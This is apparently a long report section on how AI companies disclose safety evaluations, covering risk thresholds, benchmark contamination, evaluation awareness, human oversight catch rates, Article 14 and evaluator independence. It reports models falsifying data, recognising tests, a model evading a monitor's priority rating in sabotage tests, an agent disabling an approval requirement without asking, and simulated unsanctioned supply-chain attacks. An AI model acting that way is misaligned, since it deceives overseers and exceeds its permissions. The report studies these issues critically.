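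The comparison with software is imperfect because developers can often repair a software flaw completely, while OpenAI expects some jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind. If a weakness has no complete fix, a company that waits for one might never publish. A set deadline is still useful, because the company could then publish the type of failure, its severity and the steps taken to address it, without revealing the attack itself.

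Gray Swan's competition shows that partial publication is practical. The organisers released their test environment and 95 attacks on Qwen, an open model. None of these attacks had worked on the closed models. They gave each company the attacks on its own models, and gave everything to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Outsiders can therefore run the tests with their own attacks, and the institutes can check the full results.

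The security objection is much weaker for numbers. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning how many people tested a model, how many serious failures they found or how many fixes held. A breakdown by setting might reveal where a product is weakest, which could justify a short delay in publishing it, but attackers can often learn this by trying the product. Feffer and colleagues wanted companies to name the significant risks their testers had knowingly left out, and considered the cost of the exercise fairly safe to publish. Their 2026 study suggests that when a company can't publish its instructions to testers, it should at least describe them, including their length, the harms they list and whether they contain examples.

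Outside evaluators face the same choice between a summary and a full report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that readers of a summary can't assess the evidence, and that companies may press evaluators to omit a near miss because it did no harm. A detailed report takes more work and is more likely to expose weaknesses. In either case, the evaluators could state whether anything removed from the public version was material to their conclusions. This would help attackers very little, but it would tell readers whether the missing details should worry them.

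## The test details a reader needs to interpret a safety result

Companies often claim that a model is below a risk threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which they have promised stronger protections. For example, OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without a person. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI concluded that Astra is below this threshold because it fell short on all four tests of the relevant abilities.

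OpenAI's conclusion is only as reliable as the tests behind it. The company needed to set the thresholds before testing, choose tests that track the harm, and try hard to bring out everything the model can do. Readers also need to know how well people do on the same tasks, which version of the model OpenAI tested, and what it would have done if the results had been worse.

### What a claim about a threshold rests on

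In one of the four tests, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein called SHP2 affect its function. OpenAI set a threshold of 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. Because the test was new, the threshold and the first result appeared in the same document, so outsiders can't check that OpenAI chose the threshold before it saw Astra's score. OpenAI calls the threshold preliminary. Now that it is public, the next model's result will be more informative, as long as OpenAI keeps the threshold or explains any change.

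A test can have a clear threshold and still measure the wrong thing. Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences, and one test checks whether a model can design fragments that get past this screening and assemble into a virus. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 met all the grading criteria for one of ten viruses. Even a "low concern" result requires meeting them for all ten. But Anthropic doubts that the test measures real danger well, because the automatic grading can reject designs that might work and accept designs that would not produce a working virus. It plans to drop the test. The model's low score is therefore weak evidence about its safety, as a high score would have been.

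Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. If testers don't try hard enough, a dangerous model can look harmless, most simply because it refuses to answer. OpenAI ran four other tests for its lower "High" threshold, which concerns helping novices make known weapons. It published two scores for each test, with the second counting refusals as successes.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | With refusals counted as successes |
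|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how (multiple choice) | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded two thresholds on the ordinary scores and three on the adjusted ones. On the know-how test, the percentages represent 38 right answers and 16 refusals or evasive replies. Counting all 16 as successes is generous, but leaving them out, as SecureBio does in its own tests, gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the threshold. If OpenAI had published only the 63.3%, readers would have mistaken refusals for inability, and a jailbreak can overcome refusals. OpenAI treats Astra as having reached the High level and warns that better prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out abilities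 that its tests missed.

Most of these thresholds are based on human experts' scores. On the virology test, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. Anthropic uses the experts' average as its threshold, while OpenAI set its threshold near the 80th-percentile expert's score. Astra and Mythos 5.1 score far above both thresholds, but a weaker model could pass one company's and not the other's.

Without a human baseline, readers may see that a model has improved but not whether it has become dangerous. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores only with those of other Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added expert scores to Google's chart. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the experts, who took a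 harder version of the virology test.

Readers also need to know which version of a model the testers used. When outsiders tested Claude Fable 5, its safeguards passed some questions to the older Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on about 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis' main index, which included the older model's answers in Fable's score. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. It found that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, so a "Fable 5" biology score with those answers included would mostly measure Opus 4.8.

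Finally, readers need to know what a company does when a result reaches a threshold. A version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and the model was trying to influence simulated people. Those are good reasons, but a company that can set aside a result after seeing it has a lot of freedom to decide whether its model has reached a threshold.

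Companies' general safety policies leave them similar freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases like "may consider" about major steps such as pausing development. The scores cover only what companies wrote, and their actual practice may be better or worse. The vagueness is only partly because the field is new, since a company that matched the highest-scoring policy on each criterion would score 54%.

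A company shouldn't have to withhold a model because of a test it has good reason to think is broken. Reed and colleagues suggest a reasonable compromise, in which companies publish in advance what kind of evidence would normally raise their assessment of the risk, but can revise those criteria as they learn more.

### STREAM and its first results

Few readers will remember to check all of these details, so a standard list would help them notice what is missing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a list for benchmarks of biological and chemical weapons abilities. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies before proposing it. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat, the design and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline and the interpretation. Some criteria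 are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

The criteria on interpretation go furthest beyond what companies usually publish. A company should state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, how long it had to interpret the results before release, and whether there was any notable disagreement about them. If some details could help a person build a weapon, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company omit them from the report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could meet every criterion while describing a poor test.

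Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least partly for some test, and for eight of those, at least one report met it fully. Reporting on any single test was much less complete. The best-reported test met at least partly 11 of 20 applicable criteria in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

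None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. No company gave an example question, fully explained how it elicited the model's capabilities, or said concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. For example, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions as testing knowledge of biological weapons and the steps in making them. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a complicated procedure. A single question with the sensitive parts removed would have made this clear.

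The scoring involved judgement, and all three researchers had helped write STREAM. They sent draft assessments to the companies for comment. The reports came out before STREAM existed, so they show what companies chose to disclose without it.

Small omissions can hide important results. For o3, OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct statement, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI's reporting has since improved. It used the harder version for Astra, and it also published its thresholds, which Reed and colleagues had encouraged it to do.

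### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

STREAM covers one kind of test in one area of risk. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is much broader, with 100 indicators on subjects such as training data, computing power, risk tests and the effects of a model after release. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 prepared reports on their own practices. The researchers gathered the information on the other six, with some help from an AI agent, and gave companies a chance to clarify their practices.

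The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney had the lowest scores, at 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

The fall in the average score overstates the decline in companies' disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators, made several more demanding, and added four companies with low scores. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

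Some of the decline was real, however. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. The 2025 edition, which came out in December, appears to be the latest, so the index doesn't yet cover the system cards of 2026.

A low score doesn't mean a company's models are unsafe, since many of the indicators have little to do with safety. On testing, Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to publish results but gave limited information about their methods, often too little for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

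### When a model has seen the questions before

If a model's training data contain questions from a test, the model can answer them from memory. Suppose a model can solve half of all new problems of the kind in a 100-problem test, but 20 of the test's problems were in its training data. If it remembers all 20 answers and solves half of the other 80 problems, it scores 60% instead of 50%. Test questions can get into training data by accident, because companies train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people copy and discuss popular tests.

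Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI warned that overlap between the test and Astra's training data may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI also built a version of the test using only flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, so at least some of its advantage did not come from memorisation.

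In a test of dangerous abilities, overlap between the training data and the test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so it is unlikely to undermine a claim that the model stays below a threshold. Overlap is more worrying in tests of good behaviour, because a model trained on the test looks safer than it is. When OpenAI revised the Astra card on September 9, it clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training.

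The revision also explains how Astra's training relates to the test with decoy targets. OpenAI devised that test after its models were involved in a security incident at Hugging Face while working on very hard hacking problems. OpenAI didn't train Astra on similar decoys, but it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. That is a legitimate way to get a good score, since such training is meant to improve behaviour in new situations.

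Companies can also reduce overlap by testing with unpublished material, as OpenAI did with laboratory data in its new biology tests. But this doesn't show how much overlap there is in the public benchmarks companies still quote.

### When a model recognises a test

OpenAI suggests treating results affected by evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, much like results from a test the model saw in training, because in both cases good behaviour in the test may not carry over to ordinary use. A model might also hide dangerous abilities by deliberately underperforming when tested for them.

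Suppose a model takes an unauthorised action in 1% of ordinary tasks but never does so when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half of the trials, testers will measure a rate of 0.5%. If it suspects a test in 95% of trials, the measured rate will be 0.05%, and testers who run 1,000 trials will more likely than not see no unauthorised actions.

Testers usually measure test awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for comments about being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such comments in 41.1% of Astra's samples at very high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence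 about Astra's alignment, because of this awareness and because it had only three days for testing.

Even if awareness of being tested had hidden half of Astra's falsifications, the true rate would be about 0.34%, far below 36%. This estimate assumes that every suspicion appears in Astra's reasoning and that Astra is equally likely to identify any scenario as a test. If it is best at identifying the scenarios that would otherwise lead it to falsify, the true rate could be much higher.

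In its simulation of coding tasks from its own staff, OpenAI found signs of awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When it excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. Awareness that the models put into words therefore doesn't explain Astra's improvement.

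OpenAI also had GPT-5.6 Sol compare real runs with simulated ones and identify which were real. It mistook Astra's simulated runs for the real ones 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic, but Astra may detect differences that GPT-5.6 Sol missed.

Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In one simulated conversation, the model spent many months supporting a user who had become heavily dependent on it, and it behaved well. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the tool's descriptions included "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Anthropic mostly looked at transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so this doesn't show how common unspoken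 awareness is. It does mean that a count of test awareness based on written reasoning can be too low.

It is unclear how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

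OpenAI took the problem seriously in the caveats it added on September 9, six days after it released Astra. It now warns that the absence of failures in its tests doesn't show that Astra will be reliable in other settings. The test with decoys, for instance, covered only two planted services. OpenAI asks readers to consider the results together with the remaining failures, the findings on awareness and the limits of monitoring. It also clarified that it measures only awareness that appears in written reasoning, and removed a chart it thought could cause confusion.

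In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from tests in which the model had the chance to commit blackmail or attempt murder. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes the company's explanation that it had often recognised the tests, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. Withholding the full results was better than advertising a good score, but readers would have learned more from the score together with how often the model recognised the tests.

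Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment that seemed to have accidental internet access. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes this, the results are much less alarming. But a model can be wrong about what is real. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies decided that parts of their environment were simulated before they acted outside the limits of their task.

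## What a description of human oversight should say

Companies also reassure the public by saying that people oversee their AI systems, often with the phrase "a human in the loop". Good oversight can catch mistakes that tests missed, but the phrase covers at least four arrangements, some of which protect users much better than others.

A person may have to approve each action before the system takes it, as when an assistant prepares a payment and waits for its user to confirm. This can prevent harm if the person reads what they are approving. Reviewers may instead check only a sample of outputs. Someone may watch the system as it runs and have the power to stop it. Stopping it limits the damage but may come too late to prevent it. Or people may be able to appeal the system's decisions about them to a human. Appeals help only those who notice a mistake and complain, usually after it has affected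 them.

OpenAI combines several of these arrangements for GPT-6 Astra. A confirmation policy tells the model to get the user's approval before it makes purchases or sends certain messages. An automated monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem. In some products, the user then sees an explanation and decides whether to resume. OpenAI warns that the monitor runs while the agent is working, so harm can occur before it intervenes. The monitor doesn't cover one of OpenAI's developer interfaces, and for some requests through another, it can send alerts but can't pause the work.

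Software therefore does most of the monitoring, and people see mainly what it flags. OpenAI's production monitoring pages the security team only about problems it rates as highest priority. In sabotage tests, GPT-6 Sol had some success at avoiding that rating.

A company that promises its AI will seek human approval should also explain what the AI does when nobody answers. According to OpenAI's launch post, Astra proceeds with sensible assumptions where appropriate and otherwise waits. It may not always judge well which to do. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra often asked for permission to take certain actions (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%).

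An agent can remove the approval step. In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the changes. Without asking, Astra turned off the requirement that the helper get approval for each action. Behaviour this serious was rare, with 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, but an outsider who read only that the product asks for approval wouldn't know it could happen.

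### Twelve errors out of 200

A company can truthfully call a product human-reviewed even when the review barely lowers its error rate. Suppose a product makes 10,000 outputs a day and 2% of them are wrong. Reviewers check a random 10% before customers see them, and catch 60% of the errors in that sample. The sample contains about 20 of the day's 200 errors, and the reviewers stop about 12. The other 188 reach customers, so the error rate falls from 2% to 1.88%.

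| What reviewers check | Share of errors they catch | Errors stopped | Errors that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 10% | 60% | 12 | 188 |
| A random 10% | 90% | 18 | 182 |
| The riskiest 10%, containing half of all errors | 60% | 60 | 140 |
| Everything | 60% | 120 | 80 |

Better reviewers make little difference when they see so few of the outputs. Sending them the riskiest outputs helps much more, if the company can tell which those are. Checking every output helps most but takes ten times as much work. If the same staff did it, they would have a tenth of the time for each output and would probably catch fewer errors.

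Reviewing a random sample is more useful for measuring errors than for stopping them. The reviewers in the example find 12 errors in 1,000 outputs, or 1.2%. If the company knows that they catch only 60% of errors, it can estimate the true rate at 2%. A company that doesn't know its reviewers' catch rate will think its product makes fewer errors than it does. Finding and fixing the cause of the 12 errors might also prevent far more than 12.

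A company can measure the catch rate by planting known errors among the real outputs. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray scans that security staff check. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The planted errors should resemble real ones, because reviewers will catch nearly all obvious errors.

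How often reviewers intervene is also worth publishing, but hard to interpret alone. Reviewers who change 1% of outputs may be overseeing an excellent system, or they may be missing most of the mistakes. Reviewers may also reject good outputs. If those in the example wrongly rejected 2% of the correct outputs they saw, they would block about 20 good outputs a day while stopping 12 bad ones.

A description that outsiders could check needn't be long. A company that uses AI to write letters to insurance customers might publish this:

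> Five trained claims handlers review a random 10% of letters before we send them. They spend about two minutes on each, with the customer's file open, and can change or withhold any letter. Last month they changed 1.2% of the letters they saw. They caught 60 of 100 errors we planted.

A reader of this description learns who reviews the letters, how many they see, how much time and information they have, what they can do and how well they do it. An auditor could check each statement against staff rotas and review logs. The reader can also work out that the review stops only about 6% of all errors, a figure the company might not want to publicize.

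OpenAI has run a test of this kind on Auto-review, the second model that blocks unsafe commands and checks the actions of dots, the company's always-on agents. OpenAI took records of its employees' dots and had Astra edit them so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by removing the user's permission. It made 30 such cases in each of six categories and measured how many of them Auto-review rejected. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often Auto-review rejected those. Thirty cases per category allow only a rough estimate, but the design covers both missed errors and needless refusals. The Astra card doesn't describe a similar test of the people who answer the model's requests for approval.

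### How well people catch an AI system's mistakes

People who check automated work are prone to automation bias, a tendency to accept a system's output despite information that contradicts it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured this among 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own.

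With the AI's help, physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But when a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. Reviewers might do worse if they see the AI's answer before forming their own view.

When physicians judged that none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept their own in 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random, so some of the difference may come from harder questions. The physicians also had some reason to trust the sources, since the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found a supporting source and 65.8% when they did not. A company that shows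 its reviewers citations should therefore plant some errors that have plausible citations.

The choice of denominator matters as much here as it does for hallucination rates. Physicians switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 17 decisions. That is 2.3% of all 736 decisions, but 35% of the 48 in which the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. A company could truthfully publish either figure, but only the 35% shows how well people resist the AI's errors.

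The same problem affects a result from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). In its randomised trial, adopting an AI error made a pathologist's diagnosis worse in only 12 of the observations made with AI help, or 0.2%. This is a good result for pathologists and AI combined. But the percentage includes observations where the AI was right, so it could be low because the pathologists were vigilant or because the AI rarely made errors.

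Other experts have done worse with AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of the cells in a sample. Across 560 assessments with AI help, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. A company that reports only how often its reviewers make mistakes could miss that increase in error size.

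Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build confidence, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the results don't predict error rates in a real clinic.

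People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. All of the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much the training helped. But a company that says only that its reviewers are trained has not shown that they catch errors.

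The way a review task is set up can also discourage corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when that took extra effort. If reviewers can approve an output with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the description should mention this.

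Some of the research may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to be careful, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks similar to their usual work found much weaker evidence or none. Because results vary so much with the people and the task, a company has to measure how often its own reviewers catch the AI's errors rather than rely on a rate from someone else's study.

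### Can oversight make a flawed system look acceptable?

Ben Green argues that promises of human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which he argues the evidence contradicts. A government can then adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will supposedly catch its errors, and blame that person when the errors get through. In his view, the government would have had to defend the algorithm itself if there had been no human oversight.

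The reviewers in the earlier example show how this could happen in a company. If one person had to check all 1,000 sampled outputs in an eight-hour day, they would have about 29 seconds for each. The company could still point to human review when a customer complained, and the reviewer might get the blame for an error that few people would have caught in that time. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, reports Green's later observation that overseers are often "on a tight schedule".

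The dermatology study is limited evidence that Green is too pessimistic about people. The physicians corrected nearly five times as many answers as they spoiled, and they resisted most of the AI's errors. But they had already answered each question themselves, which few reviewers of AI outputs have time to do. The study also shows that an AI can improve a physician's answers, whereas companies that call outputs "human-reviewed" usually imply that a person improves the AI's.

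Weak oversight is better than none if the company would have released the same product anyway, since stopping 12 errors is better than stopping none. But if the promise of review persuaded the company to release the product, or a customer to rely on it, the comparison should be with a better product or no product, and stopping 12 errors may not make up for the 188 that got through.

Green's argument is strongest against oversight that nobody has measured. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves it, but does not propose removing people from decisions. A company could meet part of this demand by publishing its reviewers' catch rate. It would also have to treat a bad catch rate as a reason to change the product, because otherwise publishing the figure would be just another way to make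 the oversight look serious.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or policing. Under *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

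The people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a name. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This protects better than having a second person sign off on the first one's decision, because the second person can't defer to the first. Two people who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their mistakes were independent, but fewer if they both misjudged the same blurry images.

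The five abilities are sensible, but a company can provide all of them without knowing whether its overseers catch anything. BAUER GROUP's unfinished compliance page, *Human Oversight*, lists a kill switch as its stop mechanism. A reader would also want to know who can use such a switch, how quickly, and whether anyone has. Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate or a share of outputs that people must review, but a regulator could perhaps argue that a company can't show its oversight is effective if it has never measured it.

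The requirement on automation bias is unusual because it turns a finding from psychology into law. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires developers to enable awareness of the bias, and that it divides responsibility for reducing the bias unevenly between developers and the organisations that use their systems. Both can contribute to the bias. In medicine, for example, the developer decides how easy it is to reject an output, and the hospital decides how many cases each doctor must check. A patient therefore can't learn from a developer's description of its oversight features how well a particular hospital uses them.

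### What OpenAI's confirmation policy changed

OpenAI has measured the effect of one form of oversight, a confirmation policy. Most descriptions of oversight include no such measurement. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, OpenAI counted unwanted outcomes, such as leaked data or unauthorised purchases, with and without the policy.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, without policy | Astra, with policy |
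|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate by more than half, which is good evidence that it works for that model. Astra did better without the policy than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it, so replacing the model helped more than adding the policy.

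The policy may have made no difference for Astra. OpenAI writes that the policy reduced the rate further, but doesn't give the number of tasks. With 1,000 tasks in each condition, the difference of 0.4 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points. OpenAI would need around 15,000 tasks in each condition to be reasonably sure that the improvement was real, or fewer if it ran the same tasks in both conditions and compared the results for each task. The 10.8-point improvement for GPT-5.6 Sol would be clear with 100 tasks in each condition.

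The policy may plausibly help Astra less. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so it may already avoid most of the mistakes that the policy would prevent. The remaining failures may be cases where the model fails to recognise that it should request approval, for example because it has confused two similar files and is sending the wrong one. The user then has no chance to refuse.

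These results also measure the models' behaviour rather than how well people oversee them. OpenAI doesn't report how often the models asked for approval, how the user in the tests responded, or how real users respond. Someone who gets 50 harmless requests a day may stop reading them and approve a harmful one. An unwanted purchase approved this way would count as authorised. OpenAI could find out how often this happens by adding a few harmful requests to a trial with volunteers and counting how many they approve.

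## What makes an outside evaluation independent

A company that measures how often its reviewers catch errors can make the figure more believable by letting outsiders check it. The value of this check depends on who chooses the questions, who pays, what access the testers get, how long they have, who may edit their report, and whether they can publish it if the company objects. Testers can be independent in some of these ways and not in others.

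Testers who work only with evidence the company selected may never learn what it left out. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of Anthropic's August report for METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their models. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they could criticise its reasoning but couldn't search for missing evidence.

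METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. Other funders committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. But a company that can withdraw a tester's access still has some of the power of a paying client. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected its judgement calls. It rarely fought redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

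How much even a well-placed tester can find depends on the time available. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 2,000 and a tester can do 500 runs a day, the tester has about a 53% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in three days, and about a 92% chance in ten. Extra days also let the tester read the transcripts and design a new test around anything odd, which probably matters more than the number of runs.

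Companies' control over publication varies a lot, even between the same two organisations. METR (2026) drafted the September summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could then edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. Anthropic could have blocked the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In the spring pilot, no company could veto METR's public report, but each could leave without METR telling anyone. This creates the same problem as publishing five passes out of 20, because readers see only the companies that stayed.

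A company's veto over publication matters even when it isn't used, because evaluators who know about it may soften a draft before the company sees it. Readers also never learn about the reviews a company blocked. If an independent result must come from a body that can publish without the developer's approval, the October review was not independent, even though its conclusions appear to be METR's own.

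| Arrangement | Who chose the tests | Access and time | The company's power over the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private red-teaming firms on GPT-6 Astra | The firms chose attacks, and OpenAI decided which successes counted | Could see which safeguard had blocked them | OpenAI reported the results |
| Apollo Research on GPT-6 Astra | Apollo | Three days | OpenAI published the results in its own card |
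| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR, but most of the evidence came from Anthropic | Ten business days, with the model's reasoning visible | Anthropic could edit the text |
| UK AI Security Institute on GPT-6 Astra | The institute | Before release, with the cyber filters off | OpenAI's card covered the work, and the institute also published its own report |
| Public benchmark through ordinary access | The benchmark's owner | The product as sold, for as long as the owner likes | None |
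| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | METR | Eleven weeks, with internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| Full audit, as proposed | The auditor | Deep access, renewed regularly | The company could correct factual errors and redact the public version |

Testers tend to have either good access or full freedom to publish. The firms that attacked Astra saw more than any customer could, but readers have only OpenAI's account of what they found. Anyone who runs a public benchmark can publish whatever they like, but can't see an unreleased model or switch off a filter.

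### The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, and by Apollo Research. The card gives Apollo's alignment tests less than a page, but it includes Apollo's warning not to rely on the low rates of misbehaviour in those tests. Publishing the warning was candid of OpenAI, though a longer testing window would have dealt with one of Apollo's reasons for it.

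AISI also published its own account, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), on September 28, 25 days after the launch. It describes tests in which Astra had to complete a hacking exercise and could stray outside it. Astra created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. This is a supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with software that other people will install. Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The tests took place in a simulation run by another language model, so no real system was at risk.

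*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a much higher rate than the 12% (60 of 499 runs) in OpenAI's card. The two figures may cover different scenarios, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI understated anything. But because AISI published separately, it could put the attacks in its title, which a company is unlikely to do in a launch document.

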